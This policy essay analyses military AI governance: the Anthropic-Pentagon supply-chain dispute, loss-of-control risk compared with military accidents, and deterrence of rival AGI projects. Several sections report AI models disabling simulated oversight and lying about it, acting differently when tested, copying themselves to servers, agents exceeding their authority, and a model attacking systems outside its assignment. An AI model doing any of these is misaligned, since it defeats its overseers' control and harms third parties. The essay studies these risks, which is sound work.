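A company that sells AI can write limits into its contract or train them into its model. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, and that September it insisted on permission for "all lawful uses", according to Anthropic's court petition as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

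Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have kept it out of such weapons or guaranteed that people make that decision, because Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its review, and the Pentagon can change the directive. The Pentagon argues that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use a tool they have bought. It has a point, since voters can't remove a company's executives and a model that refuses a task during a battle could get soldiers killed.

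The penalties went far beyond ending a contract. On 27 February 2026 the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). In March he made two formal designations under different laws. One required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. The other keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon.

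Federal courts have reached opposite conclusions about the two designations. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the first in March, as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported, and struck it down on 27 August. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them. She pointed out that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology. That proposal is hard to reconcile with a fear that the company would sabotage the technology.

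On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation two to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law to address threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

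The courts disagree partly because the two cases involved different laws, but they also disagree about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government was punishing speech, while the majority in Washington concluded that it was excluding a supplier that had refused an essential contract term.

The second designation is still in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

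On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits Anthropic describes. He may have meant the company's general terms rather than those it offered the Pentagon.

Anthropic's limits did not keep Claude out of the war with Iran, where the Pentagon kept using it after the talks failed. The limits also don't bind other suppliers, and the Pentagon now has several. Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose whichever AI company it likes. A company can refuse to let the Pentagon use its model for autonomous weapons, but it can't stop the Pentagon from using a competitor's.

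NSPM-11 makes it riskier for companies to refuse. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly change an AI system on which the armed forces depend. This helps safety because an unannounced change could invalidate earlier tests. But the memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, though the text doesn't explicitly mention such limits.

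Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It could afford the dispute, since it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). A small drone-software firm with one major customer probably could not afford a similar dispute.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

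In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Unlike Directive 3000.09, it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Its principles include testing AI throughout its life, training users to avoid automation bias, and having senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. If the Pentagon followed these principles fully, it would review Maven more closely than the directive requires. But the declaration is not legally binding, and nobody inspects the states that endorse it.

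The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar statements. The United States and China both endorsed the first, at The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse a more detailed one in Seoul in 2024. In February 2026, at A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and neither the United States nor China did. Support may have fallen because the texts had become more specific or because the American government had changed.

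These statements can still give states without their own rules a model to copy, but they can't do much to slow competition between the United States and China if neither will sign even a non-binding text.

### Which rules would be hard to drop?

| Rule | Who can set it aside | Who outside the Pentagon can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review under Directive 3000.09 | The Deputy Secretary, in urgent need | Hardly anyone, because the decisions are not public |
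| Testing under the directive | The Pentagon, by rewriting the directive, and perhaps the Barrier Removal Board | Congress, if it asks |
| A supplier's limits | The Pentagon, by changing supplier | The supplier and the courts |
| The Political Declaration | Any government that endorsed it | Nobody with power to enforce it |
| A requirement in a statute | Congress | Congress and sometimes the courts |

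The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes, so Congress could protect a testing requirement by putting it into law. The software changes so fast that a law listing specific tests might soon be out of date, but a duty to report waivers would last longer. Congress could require the Pentagon to report, in secret if necessary, whenever it waives a test or a senior review, and to say which system it exempted and why. Commanders could still get a weapon quickly in an emergency, but Congress would know how often the Pentagon was skipping the checks.

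## Are military AI accidents recoverable where loss of control is not?

The main safety argument for fielding existing AI instead of racing to AGI is that people can recover from a military accident, but might not recover from losing control of a far more capable system. This is convincing for most accidents with narrow software, but much less so for an accident that starts a nuclear war, or for frontier models with wide powers inside military systems.

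The argument goes like this:

1. Military AI accidents are bounded, because each one kills a limited number of people.
2. They are visible, so somebody notices and investigates.
3. Armed forces correct the fault afterwards.
4. Loss of control might be unbounded, hidden and impossible to correct.
5. A risk that people can recover from is better than one they can't.

A state should therefore compete by fielding existing AI. This conclusion also depends on the two risks being separate, so that a state that accepts one avoids the other.

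### Do military accidents stay small?

So far, military AI accidents have been recoverable. The deadliest air defence mistake described earlier killed 290 people. The strike on the school in Minab, where AI's role is still only alleged, killed 157 people, according to the UN.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, doubts that this will last. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he argues that complex and opaque new technologies will produce accidents, and that the American national security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates. He uses "loss of control" broadly, to include accidents, sabotage and unexpected effects. Technological superiority deters attacks but doesn't prevent accidents. Rivals also copy new weapons, and Danzig expects many of those rivals to spend less on safety.

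In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow used two features of systems to explain why some small faults grow into disasters. These were complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tight coupling, which means that one failure causes the next before anyone can step in. Perrow thought a system with both features would eventually have a serious accident however careful its operators were.

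Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) applies this theory to military software and describes the dilemma behind it. Tightly coupled systems need central authority because trouble spreads fast, but complex systems need decisions by people on the spot who understand them, and an organisation can't fully do both. Ding's example is a false alarm in 1979, when American warning computers showed a major Soviet nuclear attack. Somebody had inserted a tape of training data at the same moment as a brief circuit failure in a ground station, and the United States began preparing to retaliate.

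By Perrow's standard, a guided drone that mistakes a haystack for a tank is a fairly safe system, because the error ends with that drone. A network that passes one sensor's error to fifty missile launchers is much more dangerous, even if its software makes fewer mistakes. But armed forces want such networks because they are fast.

A disaster can happen without a malfunction. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), Danzig pointed to the start of the First World War. Germany's mobilisation plans were so intricate that when the Kaiser asked to fight Russia without involving France, his generals told him it was impossible.

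### Do investigators see what went wrong?

People usually notice the deaths in a military accident, but they may not find the cause. In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, and only later investigations pointed to the ship's navigation software. Ding also notes that the Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed Aegis. He thinks boards of inquiry tend to avoid examining the design process because the officers on them don't want to implicate senior procurement officials.

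Errors in target selection may be even harder to detect. If a database wrongly lists a man as a militant and a strike kills him, the army may record him as a dead militant. Nobody would then open an investigation, and the mistake would never appear in a count of accidents.

### Do armed forces fix the faults in time?

In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot software's timing grew less precise the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists already knew this and had written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long.

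Ding argues that Perrow's theory doesn't explain Dhahran, because the engineers understood the fault and had the remedy. He blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Contractors agree on the requirements, build the system and let soldiers try it near the end, when changes are expensive. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found that 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions came at the concept stage. He contrasts this with Kessel Run, an Air Force software effort that involved users throughout, and finds that its approach reduced risks during the 2021 airlift from Kabul. His cases are all American, and he chose only a few, but they show that an armed force can learn faster if it changes how it develops software.

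Civilian companies have had similar trouble. Macrae (2021) describes a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove under the side of a truck. Another Tesla crashed the same way in 2019. CSET's *AI Accidents* warns that flawed models might stay in service for decades, just as airlines and stock exchanges still depend on a programming language from 1960.

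*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were foreseeable. That is encouraging in one way, because people can prevent what they can foresee. But it also means that an organisation may have all the information it needs and still not act. At most, the record shows that armed forces *can* correct faults after an accident, often faults they had the chance to correct before it.

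### Is loss of control always permanent?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole framework on the difference between the extremely costly cases and the impossible ones. Suppose an AI agent copied itself to rented servers around the world, and governments had to shut down data centres for a month to remove it. That would be extremely costly, but people would recover. According to the paper, even if people couldn't regain control, the result would not always be extinction.

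Other definitions of loss of control are looser. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes a European Union code of practice that covers any risk from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats loss of control as a matter of degree. So only the worst cases are irreversible, and the argument for fielding existing AI depends on how likely those cases are.

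Loss of control would probably be harder to anticipate than a missile hitting the wrong aircraft. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Models also regularly recognise when they are being tested, according to the International AI Safety Report, so they might behave well in tests and differently in use.

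### What is the evidence that it could happen?

The International AI Safety Report found that current systems showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control but fell well short of the level required. To escape control in the real world, a system would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and stop people from intervening, all in combination. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. In at least one laboratory study, however, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code to new servers.

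That assessment, from February 2026, is getting old. Its self-replication results come from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which were already old by then, and according to the report, the length of task agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later in 2026, AI agents exceeded their authority in real incidents before people contained them. In one incident, hundreds of agents hacked into another company (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026).

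Surveys suggest substantial worry among AI researchers, but they are a weak guide to the actual probability of catastrophe. The research group AI Impacts asked people who had published at leading AI venues how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% in the next survey, from December 2024. About half of the respondents gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

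Only about 10% of the people invited to take the survey replied, and researchers at the leading companies were probably underrepresented. The answers also depended heavily on wording. The median date for even odds that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the median for the automation of every *occupation* was 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. There is little reason to think their answers about extinction are more stable.

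Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on the subject, the audience's median estimate was around 50%. Forecasters in an earlier tournament put the risk of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known individuals ranging from less than 0.01% (AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9%.

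Some people close to the technology became more alarmed in 2026. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, as seeing "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These researchers know the systems well, but people who fear this outcome are more likely to choose careers in AI safety.

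### What do the sceptics say?

Some experts think AI will never be able to escape human control, and others think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. The incidents of 2026 give the second group some support, since people found the agents and stopped them. The laboratory evidence is also weaker than it sounds, because telling a model to reach its goal at all costs encourages the bad behaviour the researchers were looking for.

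Other sceptics accept that AI is dangerous but worry more about what people will do with it. In a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, most saw the major risks in how people might use AI and how its spread might affect society. Danzig similarly considers a hostile military AI an extreme case and thinks simple error is far more likely.

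But containing an agent once doesn't show that people could contain a more capable one. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes that the best argument for calling a system safe has been that it isn't clever enough to do much harm (Kreps and colleagues). He expects that argument to fail as models improve, and the case for safety would then rest only on the quality of the safeguards. The sceptics have good reasons to reject confident forecasts of doom, but showing that the risk is negligible would take much stronger evidence, which nobody has produced.

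### How do the risks compare?

An accident that leads to nuclear war belongs in a separate category, because in some ways it is closer to loss of control than to a friendly-fire incident.

| | Ordinary military accident | Accident that leads to nuclear war | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is it? | It has happened repeatedly | Low, with no cases to count | Disputed, from almost zero to almost certain |
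| How many people could it harm? | Up to a few hundred in the known cases | Many millions | Anything up to everyone |
| Can people undo the harm? | Not for the dead, but the force carries on | Partly, over decades | At great cost, or never |
| Do people learn in time? | Sometimes, often after missed warnings | Only from false alarms and near misses | Only from smaller incidents |
| Who bears it? | Crews and civilians near the fighting | The countries at war and their neighbours | Everyone |

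The row on learning most damages the case for fielding. If a force has a one-in-five chance of a serious accident each year, it will have about six in thirty years, and it can see whether its remedies are working. Rare catastrophes don't provide that feedback. If the yearly risk of nuclear war were one in 10,000, the chance of thirty years without one would be 99.7%. If the risk were ten times higher, the chance would still be 97%. After thirty years without a nuclear war, a government would therefore have learned almost nothing about which risk it had been running.

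Accidents also look less acceptable when judged by who is harmed than by the death toll alone. Soldiers accept some danger when they enlist, but the passengers on Flight 655 and the pupils in Minab had no say in the systems involved. A country that fields AI may get most of the benefit while foreigners suffer most of the accidents. A country that lost control of an AI system would suffer along with everyone else, which ought to make it more careful. Because accidents in one country can hurt others, Danzig wants rivals to agree on reporting systems and contingency plans.

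### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose fielding military AI creates a one-in-five chance each year of an accident that kills 300 people, an average of 60 deaths a year. Suppose it also adds a one-in-10,000 chance each year of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, an average of 10,000 deaths a year. The expected total is 10,060 deaths a year.

Now suppose that racing to AGI adds a yearly chance *p* of losing control so badly that all 8 billion people die. The expected deaths from racing are then 8 billion × *p* a year. This equals the expected deaths from fielding when *p* is 10,060 ÷ 8 billion, or about 1.3 in a million. If *p* is any higher, racing has more expected deaths.

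| Case (invented numbers) | Expected deaths a year from fielding | Yearly loss-of-control risk at which the ranking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents only | 60 | 7.5 in a billion |
| Accidents and a nuclear risk of 1 in 10,000 | 10,060 | 1.3 in a million |
| Ten times as many accidents, same nuclear risk | 10,600 | 1.3 in a million |
| Same accidents, nuclear risk of 1 in 1,000 | 100,060 | 12.5 in a million |

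Making ordinary accidents ten times as frequent barely moves the turning point, while making nuclear war ten times as likely moves it almost tenfold. In the basic case, nuclear war accounts for more than 99% of the expected deaths from fielding AI. A government that used this argument to justify fielding AI should therefore worry more about what its systems do near another country's nuclear forces than about whether a drone hits the wrong lorry.

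The turning point is far below most estimates of the risk of losing control. The researchers' median of 10%, spread evenly over a century, is about 1,050 in a million a year, more than 800 times the turning point. LeCun's figure, spread the same way, is less than one in a million a year, so on these numbers someone who agreed with him would prefer racing.

That comparison overstates the case against racing, though. The survey question included outcomes in which people survive but are left powerless. More importantly, the comparison should use the risk that racing adds rather than the total risk. If other countries and companies would build the same systems anyway, one government's decision not to race might remove only a small part of the danger.

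The example is also unfair to fielding because it assumes that racing adds no nuclear risk. Brundage thinks intense competition makes accidental war, preemptive war and loss of control all more likely. If the two strategies added the same nuclear risk, the added risks would cancel out and the turning point would fall to 7.5 in a billion.

### What do expected deaths leave out?

If we count only expected deaths, killing everyone is just eighty times as bad as a war that kills 100 million. Many people would say that extinction is worse than that because it also rules out every future generation, whereas billions of survivors could rebuild after the war. On their view, an even lower risk of loss of control is enough to make racing to AGI worse than fielding existing AI in the military.

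The count of expected deaths also leaves out harms that don't kill. It would be zero if AI systems permanently took power from people but left them alive, though most people would consider that a harm. It excludes injuries, fear and the injustice of who dies, as well as the benefits of either strategy, such as preventing an attack with stronger defences.

Danzig's warning about estimates is a more serious problem for the calculation. He says that nobody can reliably estimate the risks of these technologies, and the result here depends on numbers that nobody can measure. With 8 billion lives at stake, even a probability of two in a million determines the result, and no survey or experiment can distinguish that from zero. The example helps show which assumptions matter, but a government shouldn't choose a strategy based on its total.

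### Are the two risks still separate?

Fielding existing AI and racing to AGI may now involve the same models. The International AI Safety Report says that severe loss of control would require an AI system that has sufficient abilities, tends to use them against people's intentions, and operates in an environment that gives it the opportunity. Of these three conditions, armed forces have the most influence over the environment. The report divides this into the importance of what the system is connected to, the resources it can reach, and the actions it is allowed to take.

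A guidance module on a Ukrainian drone can steer one aircraft towards one target. It cannot make long plans and has almost no bearing on loss of control. A frontier model inside Maven can draw on secret intelligence and influences which targets people strike, but a person still has to order each attack. The Pentagon's Agent Network project is meant to produce agents that help run a campaign from planning to strikes, and such an agent might also have permission to act. If its model had goals the developers didn't intend, the armed forces would have given it opportunities that an office chatbot lacks.

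Putting a model on a military network doesn't make it more capable, and a network with no internet connection may limit what the model can reach. In that respect, a military deployment could be safer than a commercial one. But competition may weaken these limits. Arbel and Tokson expect that decision-makers in a race will give AI agents too much authority because the agents are faster, and will supervise them less. This could happen just as easily in a race to field AI as in a race to build it.

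The International AI Safety Report also mentions "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer really make the decisions. This can happen without any system escaping or resisting anyone. A headquarters could reach this state with today's models if its officers approved whatever the software recommended and nobody remembered how to plan without it.

Recovery would then depend on what backups the force had kept. Danzig warns that it may be impossible to deal with loss of control once people depend on a technology, and wants designers to build in safeguards from the start, such as software that shuts itself down after a set time. The Pentagon has already replaced several older data systems with Maven. If it discovered a dangerous fault in the models during a war, it could safely switch them off only if its staff still had another way to find targets and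 move supplies, and had practised using it.

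## Would fielded AI be enough if a rival reached AGI first?

A country could field existing AI well and still lose to a rival whose AI invents better weapons than anyone has now. Nuclear weapons, and the time it takes to build and learn to use anything new, make a sudden defeat less likely than supporters of a race to AGI think. But neither protects computer networks very well, so a force with older AI could be in serious trouble if the rival attacked its networks.

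### From automated research to a disarmed rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a decisive strategic advantage in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. His argument begins with AI taking over AI research. In one of the essays, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he points out that AI researchers work on computers, so AI could replace them without robots or laboratories. He expected this to be possible by the end of 2027.

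He then estimates how many artificial researchers could work at once. Tens of millions of AI chips could produce about a trillion tokens an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that is roughly the work of 200 million people, or 100 million if half the chips are used for experiments. He assumes this labour would speed up research only tenfold, because the chips available for experiments would still be limited. AI algorithms were becoming about three times more efficient each year, so ten years of progress in one year would make them 100,000 times more efficient and result in superintelligence.

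The tenfold figure is a guess, and Aschenbrenner concedes that the shortage of chips for experiments is probably the most important obstacle. He also reports his friend James Bradbury's good objection that tens of thousands of academics already do AI research yet contribute little to progress at the leading companies. This suggests that more researchers may not help much without more chips.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar military advantage. Militaries would have to turn new designs into weapons almost as fast as AI produced the designs. AI would have to master robotics, and robots would have to build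 factories that made more robots. He allows a few years' delay for this.

Finally, the leader would disarm its nuclear rivals. Better sensors would find their submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage their weapons, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. This assumes the whole operation would work the first time and rivals would not adapt while the leader prepared it.

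Aschenbrenner also describes a faster scenario, in which a lead of only months is enough because superhuman hacking shuts down the other side's forces. This scenario requires no factories, so the usual objections about production don't apply.

Some military writers accept much of this. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) writes that AGI in the wrong hands would be unstoppable by anyone without it. But his opening scenario weakens the case for racing. The United States gets AGI first, China follows within a year, and in 2030 the two systems destroy each other along with most advanced technology.

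### How much is a short lead worth?

James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, replies that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to be manufactured, which involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things, and that a military then has to learn to use it. He suspects AGI would matter most to whoever used it to make their arms industry radically more efficient, which depends more on politics and organisation than on AI. Replicator's history supports him, since the Pentagon had trouble fielding drones that companies already knew how to make.

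Aschenbrenner would answer that robots will replace many of the people who cause these delays, and that competition may force governments to remove the rules that slow military production. That could eventually be true, but people would have to build the first robot factories, and a rival could catch up in the meantime.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. If superintelligence fits a century of weapons progress into ten years, a rival that reached it four months later would be about 40 months of normal progress behind in weapons design, far less than the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. The same delay would be much more serious in software, because algorithms that improved 100,000-fold in a year would improve almost fifty-fold in four months.

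The four-month figure may not last either, because competitors learn a great deal from models that companies release, and a government that expected a decisive advantage might keep its best model secret.

### What nuclear weapons would and wouldn't protect

Fearon, who doubts that even AGI could make a disarming strike reliable, also argues that nuclear weapons changed war. The stronger side used to win wars between great powers. War between nuclear powers is more like a contest over who will accept a higher risk of nuclear war, so a country that is losing on the battlefield can still compete by accepting more risk. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

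Better missile defence would not easily change this. Aschenbrenner cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear missiles would still get through. A country that doubted its missiles would get through could smuggle bombs into its rival's cities. Fearon reports a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in large inland lakes, out of reach of enemy navies.

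He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he doubts nuclear weapons would be the main worry in that case.

Taiwan is a harder problem for the fielding strategy, because a nuclear threat is most believable when a country's own survival is at stake, and Taiwan has no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the region at the start of an attack. The United States could therefore fall behind in AI, remain safe from invasion, and still lose the war over Taiwan that it is preparing for. Fearon guesses that AGI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to move in the open. That would help Taiwan, but only if its defenders had weapons in place before the invasion.

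### Can a country threaten its rival's project?

A country that fears a rival will reach AGI first could try to stop that rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt owns the company that makes the Hornet drone, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI.

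Under MAIM, any state that tries to get sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The main trigger would be a large fleet of AI systems designing their own successors without human involvement. A rival that detected this could begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of action before the project succeeds.

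Sabotaging rivals' AGI projects could suit a country that prefers to field existing AI, because it would not have to lead the race as long as it could stop anyone else from winning. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that such sabotage is feasible because the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground and security at most AI companies is lax.

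Knowing when to act would be much harder. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that chips and data centres are poor guides to a rival's progress because better algorithms can matter as much, as they did for DeepSeek. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack by mistake. If each side expects to be attacked as soon as it nears AGI, each has a reason to strike first.

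Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, estimates in *Refining MAIM* that the Stuxnet computer worm reached only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected. If an attack destroyed 11% of a project's chips, a training run due to take 100 days would take about 112. A state that believed it was about to dominate the world would probably accept that delay. Its rival would then have to threaten something worse than sabotage, which would make a wider war more likely.

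According to Hendrycks and Khoja, researchers at RAND see another weakness. A state that voluntarily stops its project loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it has little reason to stop. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which otherwise argues for cooperation, adds that companies could protect their projects against hackers and saboteurs. Missiles would then be the only threat left, a situation the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

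Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They think clear warnings and gradual escalation would make mistakes less likely, and that even a delay is useful if it gives states time to negotiate. They also expect AI to take months or years, not days, to reach superintelligence by improving itself.

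MAIM's proponents are right that the danger existed before their proposal. But they compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons with which to respond. A threat to bomb China's data centres would be credible only if the United States were willing to risk nuclear war over a project whose progress it could not see clearly.

Some RAND researchers would prefer to make such attacks less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making America's AI industry more resilient, so that rivals gain less by attacking it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurances as well as resilience. These ideas conflict with MAIM, which works only if each side's projects stay vulnerable.

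### Cyber as the test case

A force with older AI could fall behind soonest in hacking. An attacker can copy a new program thousands of times without building a factory, and general-purpose models have improved at hacking especially quickly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in May 2026 that models' ability to carry out cyber tasks on their own was growing faster than the institute's earlier trend had suggested.

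In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. It had first treated a model as "High", the level below, only seven months earlier. The institute also tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, The Next Web reported. In nearly 30% of simulated runs, the model attacked, unprompted, a software supply chain outside its assignment, compared with about 6% for an earlier OpenAI model.

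The company assigned the "Critical" rating itself, and the tests were simulations, not attacks on a defended military network. The tests still suggest that a few months can make a large difference. They also suggest that the best available cyber weapon might attack targets its owner didn't choose, which should worry a military that fields it in a hurry.

A force confined to older models could miss flaws that an enemy's newer model would find. Suppose its network has 200 serious flaws, and its older model finds 180, which engineers fix. If the enemy's newer model can find 195, including those 180, the enemy still has 15 ways in. With the newer model, the defenders could have found those 15 too. But if they needed six months to install the fixes, they would remain exposed during that time whichever model they used. A force that is slow to install updates would benefit more from faster repairs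 than from a better model.

Defenders have some advantages. They can read their own code, disconnect important systems and keep backups that need no network. Fearon thinks nuclear commanders can protect their communications with stricter isolation, strong encryption and printed codes. He also points out that an attacker may hesitate to begin a complex operation if it suspects its own systems have been hacked. Deterrence may help too. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

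A military using older AI models could therefore probably protect its nuclear command and other systems that it can isolate. It would have much more trouble protecting supply networks, contractors and the links between ships and aircraft, which have to stay connected to be useful. China's doctrine of system destruction also targets those links. Fearon accepts that if only one side had AGI, its advantage in cyber operations could greatly help its conventional forces, at least for a while.

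The United States can field a model like Astra because American companies are in the frontier race. A country that gave up that race would have to buy, copy or steal such models. OpenAI's public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full capabilities. Such a country may therefore lag further behind in cyber operations than in ordinary office work.

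### Four policies and their bets

Masoud (2026) explains in *Diffuse and Democratize* that the choice depends partly on how fast AI improves and how easily others can copy it. If copying is easy, a lead at the frontier is brief and using AI well matters more, but if copying is hard, controlling chips and data centres matters more.

| Policy | What it bets on | What would show the bet was wrong |
|---|---|---|
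| Field existing AI only | Nobody can turn better AI into a decisive advantage before others respond | Newer models repeatedly break into well-defended military networks |
| Field it and follow the frontier at a distance | A follower can catch up within months | The leader's advantage keeps growing, or it stops releasing models that others can learn from |
| Field it while seeking a mutual slowdown | Each side will accept limits and can check the other | Inspectors find a secret project, or someone trains a frontier model on very few chips |
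| Do both at full speed | A long lead is possible, and the leader can control what it builds | Rivals keep catching up in months, or AI systems become harder to contain |

Fielding only existing AI is the cheapest policy for a government. In the United States, it would not stop the race, because companies would keep building frontier models with their own money unless the government prevented them. If the Pentagon kept buying those models, it would in effect be following the frontier. If it refused, its drones might still work well, but its networks would become easier to break into each year.

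A government that follows at a distance needs enough chips and researchers to catch up, and good enough intelligence to know when to do so. Kahl and Mitre want the government to test frontier models for military uses and for misuse, and to watch closely for breakthroughs abroad. Jackson's RAND paper argues that a country that loses the sprint could pull ahead later if it copes better with AI accidents and disruption, though it would first have to get through the months when it was behind. A follower also can't protect itself if the leader loses control of its AI.

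Aschenbrenner considers a mutual slowdown fanciful. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. In AI, he argues, a country that cheated and got a few months ahead might win everything. His objection depends on his belief that short leads are decisive. If Fearon is right that they usually aren't, cheating is less tempting and an agreement is easier to keep.

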